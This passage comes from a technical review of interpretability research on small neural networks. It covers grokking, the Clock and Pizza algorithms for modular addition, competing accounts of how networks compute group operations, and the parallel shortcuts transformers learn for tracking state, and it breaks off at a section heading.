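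Hwang and Park describe three stages. The network memorizes, then acquires the symmetries and generalizes, and finally its internal representations settle into a regular shape, such as a circle for modular addition. In this account, weight decay mainly makes the representations more regular after the network has generalized. As evidence, they trained a small network without weight decay on 80% of the pairs for modular addition, and it reached perfect held-out accuracy.

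That result shows that weight decay is not always necessary. It is weaker evidence about training on scarce data, because 80% is a large share. Nanda and colleagues' transformers, which were trained with weight decay, generalized without delay when trained on at least 60% of the pairs.

Hwang and Park also report a rough threshold in symmetry violation that, across 20 runs per task, separated the runs that reached perfect held-out accuracy from those that did not. They present this as a way to anticipate generalization. However, according to their appendix, they count a run as solved if it had reached 100% by the epoch at which they measured the violation. The threshold therefore indicates whether a network has already generalized, not whether it will do so later.

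We would also expect the two to go together because a network that confidently gives the right answer to every sum must give the same answer to 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. Its symmetry violation would be low even if symmetry had played no part in how it learned. A low value is also not enough on its own, because a network that answered 0 to everything would respect both symmetries perfectly.

Their better evidence comes from adding a penalty for breaking the symmetries. With the penalty, networks generalized sooner on all three kinds of task, and usually sooner than with other known ways of speeding up grokking. This makes it more likely that symmetry contributes to generalization. But the penalty can also give the network information that the training examples lack. If 3 + 5 is in the training set and 5 + 3 is not, requiring the same answer to both in effect gives the network the answer to 5 + 3. The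 experiment shows that learning the symmetries is enough to speed up grokking, but not that networks without the penalty generalize because they learn the symmetries.

According to *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), a stronger measure would change before generalization, help cause it, predict it in advance with known accuracy, and have a threshold that holds across tasks and seeds. The paper says no earlier explanation had supplied a single quantity that did all of this. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) measures how sharply the loss curves in directions away from the main path of training. This curvature met at least the first requirement, since it began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization. Blocking movement in those directions prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature did not make it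 happen sooner.

Grokking may have no single cause. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple statistical model that groks without weight decay, and warns that similar learning curves can have different causes. In this model, the delay before generalization depends jointly on the starting weights, the strength of the useful signal, regularization and the amount of data.

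### How often it happens

Most accounts of grokking are based on a small number of runs. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) measured how often grokking occurs in a transformer with only 11,856 weights. A run counted as a success if held-out accuracy ever reached 70%. For addition modulo 10, with ten or more seeds at each setting, the success rate was 20% without weight decay, 27% with a weight decay of 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and 0% with 1.0. Weight decay made success more likely up to a point, but some runs succeeded without it, which fits both sides of the dispute.

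The share of possible inputs in the training set also mattered. On (a·b + c·d) modulo 10, none of ten runs succeeded when trained on about 8% of the inputs, while all five runs trained on 40% succeeded. A single failed run with few examples could have led a researcher to conclude that the network lacked the capacity for the task.

Even runs with the same seed can end differently. Ootani repeated 300 runs with the same seeds, data and settings, changing only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which a computer adds numbers and therefore the rounding errors. The outcome changed in 49 runs, though the total number of successes was similar (74 with one thread and 81 with four). Switching between two kinds of processor changed 19 of 100 outcomes. Rounding may matter less in larger networks, and in this one the delay between memorizing and generalizing was short. Still, these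 results are a good reason to distrust any explanation based on one run.

Ootani also looked for the circle of numbers that Nanda and colleagues had found, but it was not there. Output scores were more periodic in networks that generalized, but Ootani points out that this is almost inevitable when the correct answers are periodic. So this network's mechanism remains largely unknown, even though its learning curve looks familiar.

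### Facts that the network cannot combine

Testing whether grokking leads to success on unfamiliar inputs requires a task that includes such inputs. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) used invented facts. Its composition task is like being told that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, then having to say in one step when Barack's wife was born. Michelle is the bridge between the two facts.

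The researchers generated 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities. They trained the network on every fact individually, but left 5% of the facts out of the two-step training questions. The in-distribution test used new two-step questions about facts that had appeared in other two-step questions during training. The out-of-distribution test used two-step questions about the 5% that the network had seen only individually.

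The network fitted its training data in about 14,000 steps, but its in-distribution accuracy was still no higher than 9.2% at that point. After about 50 times as many steps, that accuracy was almost perfect. Accuracy on the out-of-distribution questions stayed at zero, even after 2 million steps.

A second task gave a different result. The network learned facts such as people's ages and had to say which of two people was older. Again, some of the facts appeared in training but never as part of a comparison. After grokking, the network also succeeded on the out-of-distribution questions.

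Wang and colleagues explained the difference by tracing activations through the eight layers of each network. They used a form of activation patching and the logit lens, which translates an intermediate activation into the token it most resembles. In the composition network, the lower layers looked up the bridge, and the upper layers then looked up the second fact. A standard transformer has separate weights in each layer, so the upper layers needed their own copy of any fact used in the second step. Training did not lead them to store facts that never appeared in that step. On the out-of-distribution questions, the network still found the right bridge, but its upper layers had no copy of the second fact. In the comparison network, the lower layers looked up both ages at the same time, so one copy of each fact was enough.

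The experiments also refine the idea of a critical dataset size. Wang and colleagues found that the speed of grokking depended on the ratio of two-step examples to single facts, and hardly at all on the total amount of data. Circuit efficiency can explain this, because a memorizing network has to store every two-step answer, while the two-stage circuit stores at most two copies of each fact. More two-step examples per fact therefore favour the circuit, but adding facts and examples in proportion makes both solutions larger. Results from modular addition are consistent with this. About 3,800 training pairs were enough for Nanda and colleagues' network to generalize modulo 113, while about 16,000 were too few modulo 401, where they made up only 10% of the table.

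The failure on composition can be avoided. Wang and colleagues improved out-of-distribution accuracy by making layers share weights, so that the upper layers could use facts stored in the lower ones. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports success with a standard transformer on a smaller version of the task, after changing the mix of training data without adding two-step examples for the reserved facts.

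### The same curve with a different circuit

If a network shows the grokking curve, it is tempting to assume that the expected circuit has formed. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, tested this on the composition task, using transformers that share weights between layers. They called a network's path through the task a generalization circuit if the logit lens could find the bridge in its middle layers. They then trained networks on different data:

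- With two-step questions about the ordinary facts only, the network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. It took about another 200,000 steps before the bridge appeared consistently for the reserved facts, and correct answers to questions about them became stable only after 1 million steps.
- With extra questions that used each reserved fact in both the first and the second step, the circuit formed within 300,000 steps and the long wait disappeared.
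- With extra questions that used the reserved facts only in the second step, the network showed a grokking curve, but its correct answers did not come through a visible bridge. The researchers call this "fake" grokking.

So networks can form the circuit without a long delay, and they can also reach high accuracy after a long delay without forming it. He and colleagues argue that networks learn the two-step path early from the ordinary facts, and that the long delay is the time they take to connect the reserved facts to it.

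The middle layers might hold the bridge in a form that the logit lens misses, so failing to read it there does not prove that the network lacks it. But the networks also behaved differently when the researchers taught them 2,000 new facts. Those with the circuit could answer two-step questions in which the new fact came first. The "fake" grokked networks memorized the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. Even the networks with the circuit failed when the new fact came second, unless they had a long period of further training or many more examples. They had learned a path that worked for facts already connected to it, rather than a general rule for combining any two facts.

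### Memorization is a poor model of a competent wrong rule

A network that has only memorized sums modulo 113 has to guess on new ones, and a guess is right less than 1% of the time. Testing on ordinary held-out data reveals this failure. A shortcut such as EQUAL-COUNT passes that test, so memorization does not count as a shortcut. So when a network groks modular addition, the intended mechanism replaces memorization rather than a shortcut.

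In the circuit-efficiency account, that replacement happens because memorizing becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A wrong rule like EQUAL-COUNT does not, because it already gives the right label to any string added from the same source, so there is no critical dataset size at which NESTED must overtake it. Weight decay could even favour EQUAL-COUNT if it needs smaller weights, which is plausible because it can work with a single layer. Longer training might still move a network from one rule to the other, but the experiments on modular addition give no reason to expect the network to end up with the intended rule.

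The grokked composition network comes closer to the case of interest because it passes the held-out test but fails on unfamiliar questions. On those questions, however, it finds the right bridge entity but lacks the fact needed to answer. This looks more like a gap in what it has stored than competent use of a different rule.

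## Can two networks give the same correct answers by different algorithms?

Modular addition, like the SimpleLogic puzzles, has more than one correct procedure. Researchers have examined a network's output scores and internal computations to find out which one it uses, and they have disagreed about what they found.

### Adding angles or averaging points

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59: an ordinary one, and one with constant attention, whose heads gave every token the same weight whatever the input. Both learned to place the numbers around circles, as Nanda and colleagues' network had done. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the ordinary transformer then added the angles, which they call the Clock algorithm, and that the constant-attention transformer used a method they call the Pizza.

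To add angles, a network has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b. Attention can help with this, because it multiplies a token's contents by a weight that itself depends on the input. With constant attention, the network can only add the two points together before the MLP layer. The Pizza algorithm works with that sum:

1. Place a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb, as the Clock does.
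2. Average the two points. Their midpoint is cos(w(a−b)/2) times the point at angle w(a+b)/2. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the region around each line looks like two opposite slices of pizza.
3. Double the angle, so that midpoints on either side of the centre give the same result. The network can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| roughly follows cos 2t.
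4. Score each possible answer c by how well its angle matches the result.

At a single frequency, the scores are:

- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is the same for every candidate answer c, so it affects how far the right answer leads the others but not which answer leads, unless it is zero, in which case all the answers tie.

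### Eight plus two on a clock face

On a 12-hour clock at the lowest frequency, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 2 is at 60 degrees, directly opposite each other. The Pizza factor for this pair is |cos(30° × 6/2)| = |cos 90°| = 0.

| Answer to 8 + 2 | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 1 | 0 |
| 9 or 11 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 |

The midpoint of 8 and 2 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3. The Pizza score therefore cannot distinguish 8 + 2 from 9 + 3, although the two sums have different answers.

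Adding more frequencies would not fix this with a modulus of 12. At frequency 2, each hour spans 60 degrees, so 8 and 2 land on the same point and the Pizza factor is 1. But 10 and 4 also land on the same point, so they get the same score. This tie occurs at every even frequency, and 8 and 2 are still opposite at every odd frequency. A network that used only Pizza scores therefore could not distinguish between 10 and 4 as the answer to 8 + 2.

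A prime modulus such as 59 removes both problems. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite at any frequency, and because it is prime, no two numbers share a point. Numbers 29 apart are still nearly opposite at the lowest frequency, where the Pizza factor is 0.027, but at frequency 2 they are adjacent and the factor is 0.999. A network that combines several frequencies can therefore answer every sum.

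Zhong and colleagues saw this weakness when they removed all but one circle from the Pizza network's representation of the numbers. The network then got only 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between a and b. With three circles, the Pizza network got 91.4% right and the Clock network got 100%. When they isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the output scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

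### Sorting networks by algorithm

To classify networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures:

- Gradient symmetricity is high if small changes to the representations of a and b affect the output scores in the same way. Averaging treats the two numbers alike, but the Clock's multiplication generally does not. The Pizza network scored 99.37% and the Clock network 33.36%.
- Distance irrelevance is low if the score of the correct answer depends mainly on the difference between a and b, as the Pizza factor implies. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85.

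Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention rate, which runs from 0 for constant attention to 1 for ordinary attention. Networks with a low rate mostly used the Pizza and those with a high rate mostly used the Clock, and the change between them was sharp. In wider networks, the change came at a higher attention rate. They suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention, which favours the Pizza.

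Some networks fell between the two, perhaps because they used the Clock at some frequencies and the Pizza at others. But only about 34% of the one-layer transformers represented the numbers as circles, and only 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers did. Most of the networks in these experiments therefore fit neither description and added in some way that nobody had worked out.

### How the MLP layer doubles the angle

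Both Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues had checked what the MLP layer computes by running it on every input, without explaining how it does so. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, supplied an explanation for Pizza networks. Apart from the Pizza factor, each neuron computes cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ), where φ is an angle specific to that neuron, and replaces negative values with zero. This replacement is called ReLU. The neuron then contributes to the score of each answer c with a weight of about cos(wc + 2φ). With many neurons whose angles are spread around the circle, the total approximates an integral:

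∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π

Each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. In the main network, which had 512 neurons, the estimate was within 3–5% of the exact value. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, as the explanation requires.

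They also found that the Clock formula fitted the complete output scores of their main Pizza network better than the Pizza formula did, accounting for 98% of the variance against 86%, so someone who looked only at those scores would have concluded that the network used the Clock. The neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)). When a and b are opposite, cos(w(a−b)) is −1, so this term is largest at the right answer exactly where the Pizza factor vanishes. In the example of 8 + 2, it would give 10 the highest score. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles of this kind but thought they contributed little.

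### Two algorithms or one family?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza networks follow the same general plan. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, you can identify any number from 0 to 90 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. A remainder of 3 after division by 7 narrows the possibilities to one set, a remainder of 10 after division by 13 narrows them to another, and only the number 10 is in both.

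In this account, each neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and the groups at different frequencies overlap at the right answer. This works even when the modulus is prime. The theory implies that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks followed that pattern. On this view, multiplying and averaging are two ways of carrying out the same general strategy.

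Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that the two kinds of transformer are nearly the same in detail. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs. In both kinds of transformer, the inputs to the MLP neurons at a given frequency mostly formed a filled disc, which is what averaging produces. They found the same disc in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

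Their own data still show some differences. When they recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two measures, the values for the two kinds of transformer overlapped, but the distributions differed significantly, especially for gradient symmetricity. Some neurons in the ordinary transformers also contained a weaker Clock-like term. The difference between these transformers therefore looks like a matter of degree.

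Other kinds of network may rely more on multiplication. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise. Each letter stood for a number, and the model learned to draw the letter for the sum of two others. Products of the two numbers' sines and cosines dominated the input to its MLP neurons, as the Clock algorithm would require.

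### When a different mechanism matters

A Clock network and a Pizza network that answer every pair correctly both have an intended mechanism. For safety, a difference in mechanism matters only if some input makes the networks behave differently. Changing a network can create such inputs. For example, after Zhong and colleagues removed circles from the Pizza network, its errors were mainly on sums whose two numbers were nearly opposite on the remaining circles.

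When a task has too many inputs to check, a correct account of two networks' mechanisms could help researchers find an input for which the networks give different answers. Such an account is hard to get even for a very small network, as a dispute about permutations shows.

### Matrices or cosets?

Modular addition is one example of what mathematicians call a group, a set whose elements can combine and can undo one another. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine elements a and b of various groups into the result ab. They proposed one algorithm for all of them, based on a branch of mathematics called representation theory:

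1. Turn a and b into matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The matrices must be such that multiplying them corresponds to combining the elements.
2. Multiply the two matrices to get the matrix for ab.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply this by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the diagonal entries. If c is the right answer, the two cancel and this sum, called the trace, is as large as it can be.

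For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock is a special case. In a network trained on rearrangements of five objects, two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores, and removing the other 15% did not change the loss. Chughtai and colleagues also reported extracting the matrix products from the activations.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up but concluded instead that the networks use cosets. A coset is a set of rearrangements that share a certain feature, such as putting object 5 first. The simplest cosets in their networks are the even and odd rearrangements, which take an even or odd number of swaps. A neuron adds one number for the left rearrangement to another for the right one, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

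| Left | Right | Total | Neuron's output | Combined rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | Odd |

An output of 2 shows that the result is odd. An output of 0 could mean odd or even, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect the case in the last row. Other neurons help determine whether a particular object ends up in a particular position. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of object and position hold is enough to identify any rearrangement of five objects.

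Stander and colleagues argue that cosets also explain most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence, because the trace correlates with the number of cosets that ab and c share. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the even-or-odd case, where each matrix is a single number.

They also intervened on 128 networks. Reversing the signs of both numbers that a neuron adds left accuracy at 100%, but reversing only one reduced it to 0%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss. This fits the coset account, because a neuron that outputs absolute values detects both of the odd cases in the table. The matrix account gives no reason to expect an improvement.

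### An attempt to combine the two accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts correctly describe individual neurons but leave out how the neurons work together. In the paper's explanation, the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues had identified move a small set of points around among themselves. For five objects, the set can be five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. The cosets appear because all the rearrangements that move a given point to the same place form a coset.

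To test an explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without running it on every input. The better the explanation, the more checking the program can safely skip. They applied this test to 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects:

- The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network.
- Their own explanation gave an average guarantee of 50.4%, with values near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. The program took about a third as long as checking every input.

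In 45 of the networks, the researchers found on inspection that the weights did not match their explanation, so they claim to understand only about half. A guarantee of 0% does not refute an explanation, because the program may have made overly cautious assumptions. A guarantee near 100% is much stronger evidence for the explanation, since a wrong one would be unlikely to produce it.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew the coset account could not describe, and the results were in the same direction as before. An intervention, like a test input, can help distinguish between two explanations only if they predict different results.

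### Readable but not used

Darade and Thorat (2026) carried out an intervention of this kind in *Represented Is Not Computed*. Their networks received a number N below 1,000, a base B from 2 to 30, and a digit position D, counted from 0 at the right. They had to give the digit at position D when N is written in base B. For example, 255 = 15 × 16 + 15, so both of its digits in base 16 are 15. The general formula is to divide N by B^D, round down, and take the remainder after division by B.

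They trained ten-layer transformers with three seeds and got an average accuracy of 99.83% on combinations of N and B not in the training data. They then used probes to look for the quantities in the formula. The table gives the share of variance the best probe explained and the share a linear formula could predict from N, B and D alone.

| Quantity | Where the probe worked best | Probe | From N, B and D alone |
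|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | Token for D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N/B^D | Token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| N/B^D, rounded down | Token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Final digit | Output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

These results suggest that the network evaluates the formula step by step at the token for D, then passes the quotient N/B^D to the output. But probes could recover some of the intermediate quantities almost as well from untrained networks, which was one reason to doubt this explanation.

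The output depended on the token for D. When Darade and Thorat blocked the output positions' attention to that token in every layer, accuracy fell to about 32%. They then used activation patching to find out what information the output positions were getting from the token. For those positions only, they replaced the token's activations with activations from a different run, and they left everything else unchanged.

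Suppose the original run is for the digit at position 1 of 255 in base 16, which is 15, and the other run replaces 255 with 300, which makes the answer 2. If the network's output depends on the quotient stored at the token for D, patching that token replaces 255/16 ≈ 15.9 with 300/16 = 18.75, and the answer should change from 15 to 2. In the experiments, patching never changed the answer when the two runs differed only in N or only in B. When they differed only in D, the network gave the other run's answer 99.84% of the time. The output therefore depended on this token for which digit to compute, even though the quotient could also be read there.

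In a further search, Darade and Thorat found that information about N, B and D mostly reaches the output positions by separate routes. When they kept only these routes, about 20% of the attention connections they had considered, the networks still scored 93.4%. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three numbers, so the networks may still carry out some version of the formula there.

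## What shortcuts do networks learn when they must track a changing state?

The networks that learned modular addition combined two numbers in one step. Following a board game or the variables in a computer program takes many steps, and each step changes the state that the next one acts on. A person would normally take these steps in order, but a transformer usually has far fewer layers than its input has tokens, so it cannot give each step its own layer.

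### A machine with two states

A finite automaton is a simple model of such a process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of inputs, and a rule δ that gives the next state from the current state and the next input: q(t) = δ(q(t−1), x(t)). A light switch is an automaton with two states, off and on. The input 1 flips the switch and the input 0 leaves it alone. If the light starts off, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 take it through these states:

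| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light afterwards | On | On | Off | On |

The light is on whenever the number of 1s so far is odd, so this automaton computes parity.

A recurrent network can apply the rule directly, because it carries a summary forward from each token to the next. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, worked out how many layers a transformer of reasonable width needs to get the same states for a sequence of T inputs:

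- For every finite automaton, a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of T is enough. Doubling the length of the sequence adds roughly a constant number of layers.
- For automata that mathematicians call solvable, a fixed number of layers is enough however long the sequence is. These automata can be built from simple memory units and counters that wrap around, as a clock does. Parity is one of them.
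- For all other automata, no fixed number of layers is enough, unless a standard conjecture about the limits of parallel computation is false. The smallest example has 60 states, which are the even rearrangements of five objects.

The first result relies on combining inputs before the state is known. For example, two flips of a light switch cancel out, whether the light started on or off. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) illustrates this with parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd or even. The first layer computes the parity of each pair of bits, the second combines pairs into groups of four, and so on, so ten layers are enough for 1,024 bits. A single layer can also compute parity. An attention head averages the bits, which reveals how many 1s there are, and the MLP computes the parity from that count.

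Liu and colleagues call all these solutions shortcuts because they use far fewer layers than there are steps. But they can give the correct state for every sequence of up to T inputs, so they are not necessarily shortcuts in the sense used so far. If the task covers only those lengths, such a solution is an intended mechanism, and "parallel solution" is a clearer name. By contrast, a statistical cue, such as the number of rules in a SimpleLogic puzzle, gives wrong answers on some inputs of familiar size, even if a network uses it perfectly.

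### Counts that the network has rarely seen

To test whether training finds parallel solutions, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. The possible sequences were far too numerous for a network to memorize. For every automaton, at some depth, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences. Reaching this accuracy took 13 layers for tracking rearrangements of five objects, but only one for a bracket task. Typical runs were often less accurate. On parity with eight layers, for example, the best run scored 99.7% and the median run 84.9%.

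The researchers then trained parity networks on sequences of 40 bits in which 0 and 1 were equally likely, and tested them on sequences of the same length with different proportions of 1s. Accuracy fell sharply as the proportion moved away from one half. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, stayed at 100%.

Liu and colleagues suspected that the transformers were counting the 1s and then converting the count to odd or even. A network that learns this conversion separately for each count will have trouble with counts it has rarely seen. In a sequence of 40 fair bits, the count is usually close to 20. A count of 36 or more occurs in about one in 11 million sequences, and the training runs used at most 5 million. The average count rises to 36 when each bit has a 90% chance of being a 1.

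Accuracy on the test sequences, sorted by count, was lower for counts that were rarer in training, which supported this explanation. It was also lower for small counts than for equally rare large ones. In training, small counts occur mostly near the start of a sequence, so the networks may have learned to link the count to the position. Consistent with this, randomly shifting the position numbers during training greatly improved accuracy on small counts.

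Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than 40 bits. Shifting the positions helped here too, but not enough to make the networks reliable. Length alone does not seem to explain the drop. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), transformers kept near-perfect accuracy on counting and majority tasks with strings up to three times as long as those in training, but failed on a parity task.

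If Liu and colleagues are right about the mechanism, this failure occurs because the network reaches a count for which it has no reliable answer, not because it switches to another definite rule. Accuracy alone cannot establish this. A network that computed the parity of the first 40 bits and ignored the rest would follow a consistent wrong rule, but on longer random strings it would be right half the time, as would a network that guessed. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare individual answers with those each wrong rule would give, as McCoy and colleagues did with English questions.

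### Writing down every state

Liu and colleagues also tried to make transformers work step by step. They gave the network a scratchpad, where it wrote the state after each input and could read that state when predicting the next one. This alone did not improve accuracy on longer sequences. A network can still use a parallel solution that does not depend on what it has written.

They therefore added a recency bias, which makes attention favour nearby tokens. The nearest tokens are the latest input and the latest written state, which are all the network needs to apply the rule. With both changes, the transformers had perfect accuracy on parity when the proportion of 1s changed and when the sequences became longer. They also succeeded on longer sequences of brackets. However, the network is slower because it again takes one step for each input.

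Written steps do not guarantee success on longer inputs for every automaton. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) proves that, with a fixed set of tokens, such a guarantee is possible only for problems that a certain class of shallow circuits can solve. That class includes parity, but it does not include tracking five objects if the conjecture mentioned above is true.

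### Two ways to follow a shuffle

Parity is so simple that its parallel solutions are hard to tell apart. Tracking the order of shuffled objects gives researchers more ways to distinguish these solutions. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to read a series of rearrangements of three or five objects and give the resulting order after each one. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements for each task. Most of their networks started from Pythia, a family of small language models pretrained on ordinary text.

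They found two algorithms. To see how these work, take three objects in the order ABC and apply four moves:

1. Swap the first two objects.
2. Move the first object to the end.
3. Swap the last two objects.
4. Swap the first two objects.

Going through the moves in order gives BAC, ACB, ABC and finally BAC.

The associative algorithm combines neighbouring moves first. Moves 1 and 2 together swap the last two objects, and moves 3 and 4 together bring the last object to the front. Applying these two combined moves to ABC gives ACB and then BAC. Each layer can double the number of moves combined, so the network can find the order after move 4 without working out the order after move 1.

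The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the result is an odd or even rearrangement. Moves 1, 3 and 4 are single swaps, so they are odd. Move 2 is equivalent to two swaps, so it is even. Three odd moves make an odd result, which leaves BAC, ACB and CBA out of the six possible orders. The network then combines moves in groups to find which of the three is correct. For example, it might work out where C ends up. The first pair of moves takes C to the middle and the second pair takes it to the end. BAC is the only odd order with C at the end, so it is the result.

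Li and colleagues leave open how the network combines moves in that second stage, because different runs seem to represent the missing information differently. In networks trained on three objects, they found the six possible orders arranged like the corners of a triangular prism. One direction separated odd orders from even ones, and the other two separated the orders into three pairs, which varied from run to run.

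### Telling the two algorithms apart

Both algorithms give the same answers when they work, so Li and colleagues had to look inside the networks. They trained probes to read either the final order or just its parity from each layer. They also used a form of activation patching, in which they changed the first move of a sequence, ran the network on the altered version, and copied in activations from the original run at every position up to a chosen point. They then checked whether this restored the original answer.

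| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the final order | Works on exponentially longer sequences in deeper layers | Same |
| Probe for parity | Works only at the last layer, or not at all | Works from an early layer |
| Patching when the altered move leaves parity unchanged | The stretch that can be copied without effect grows exponentially with depth | Same |
| Patching when the altered move changes parity | Same pattern as above | After the early layers, copying can restore other information but not parity |
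| Attention | Connections form a rough tree | Some early heads attend mainly to odd moves |

The patching pattern follows from how information moves through the network. In the early layers, information about the first move is still near the start of the sequence, so copying a short stretch of activations from the original run restores the answer. In deeper layers, later positions already have that information, so copying the same stretch does nothing. In a parity-associative network, the final position gets the parity early on. Copying activations after that point leaves the final position with the parity of the altered sequence, so the network tends to give an order with the wrong parity, even if other information about the order is right.

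The attention heads provide separate evidence. In a parity-associative network trained on three objects, one head attended significantly more to odd moves than to even ones at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested. In the associative network, no head did so at more than 3.3% of lengths.

The tests also counted against two other possibilities. A network that took one step per layer would solve sequences whose length grew in proportion to depth, and a fully parallel network would solve every length at about the same layer. Li and colleagues found neither pattern, although a fixed number of layers is theoretically enough for three objects. They caution that a network using a given algorithm would pass the tests for it, but passing does not prove that the network uses that algorithm, because it could be doing something more complicated that produces the same results.

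### Longer shuffles and early signs

Both kinds of network were nearly perfect up to a certain length, usually close to the training length, and then became much less accurate. Associative networks generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98%, separately for the exact order and for its parity. The two lengths were the same in associative networks, but in parity-associative networks the length was greater for parity.

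When an associative network fails, it loses parity and the rest of the order together, which is a breakdown. A parity-associative network first enters a range of lengths where its answers have the right parity but are often the wrong order. This is a partial breakdown, because the network still computes parity competently but its method for finding the rest of the order has stopped working. It isn't consistently applying a different rule for shuffling objects.

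The difference between the networks appeared early in training. Associative networks improved on parity and on the exact order at the same time. Parity-associative networks first learned the parity of every sequence up to 100 moves and then the exact orders, and their loss fell in two stages. Associative networks also tended to converge faster and to a lower final loss. After 10,000 training steps, Li and colleagues could classify a network from its accuracy at different sequence lengths, without waiting for the patterns in its activations to develop.

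In a smaller experiment, they trained five networks on sequences that gradually became longer. Two became associative and three became parity-associative, so starting with short sequences did not favour either algorithm. All five were perfect on the first 25 moves, but when training moved on to 50 moves, only the associative networks already generalized to the new length.

### How often each appears, and how to steer training

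Changing only the order of the training examples could change which algorithm the same model learned. Li and colleagues compared several sizes of two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, with up to 12 data orders. GPT-2 networks split about evenly between the algorithms, whether or not they had first trained on text. Pythia networks tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had first trained on text and the parity-associative algorithm if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference.

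A preliminary task could change these tendencies:

- Training a network to predict only the parity of a shuffle led it to learn the parity-associative algorithm afterwards. This worked even on Pythia networks that had trained on text, which otherwise tended to become associative.
- Training on artificial "documents" led networks that started from random weights to learn the associative algorithm every time. The words in these documents were the six rearrangements of three objects, and each document mixed a few topics that favoured different words. A second set of topics had the same effect.
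- Training on documents of randomly chosen rearrangements did not change how often each algorithm appeared.

The effect of the parity task is easy to understand, because a network that already computes parity can build on it. It is less clear why the topic documents favour the associative algorithm. The random documents used the same words and the same kind of next-word prediction, so these cannot fully explain the effect, and the statistical structure of the documents must matter somehow.

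In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on shuffles while also rewarding an early layer for making parity readable. This consistently produced the parity-associative algorithm. The networks usually generalized better if that layer also had to keep the original move readable. Computing parity early may therefore do less harm when the network also preserves the information it needs for the rest of the answer.

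### Knowing the parity and guessing the rest

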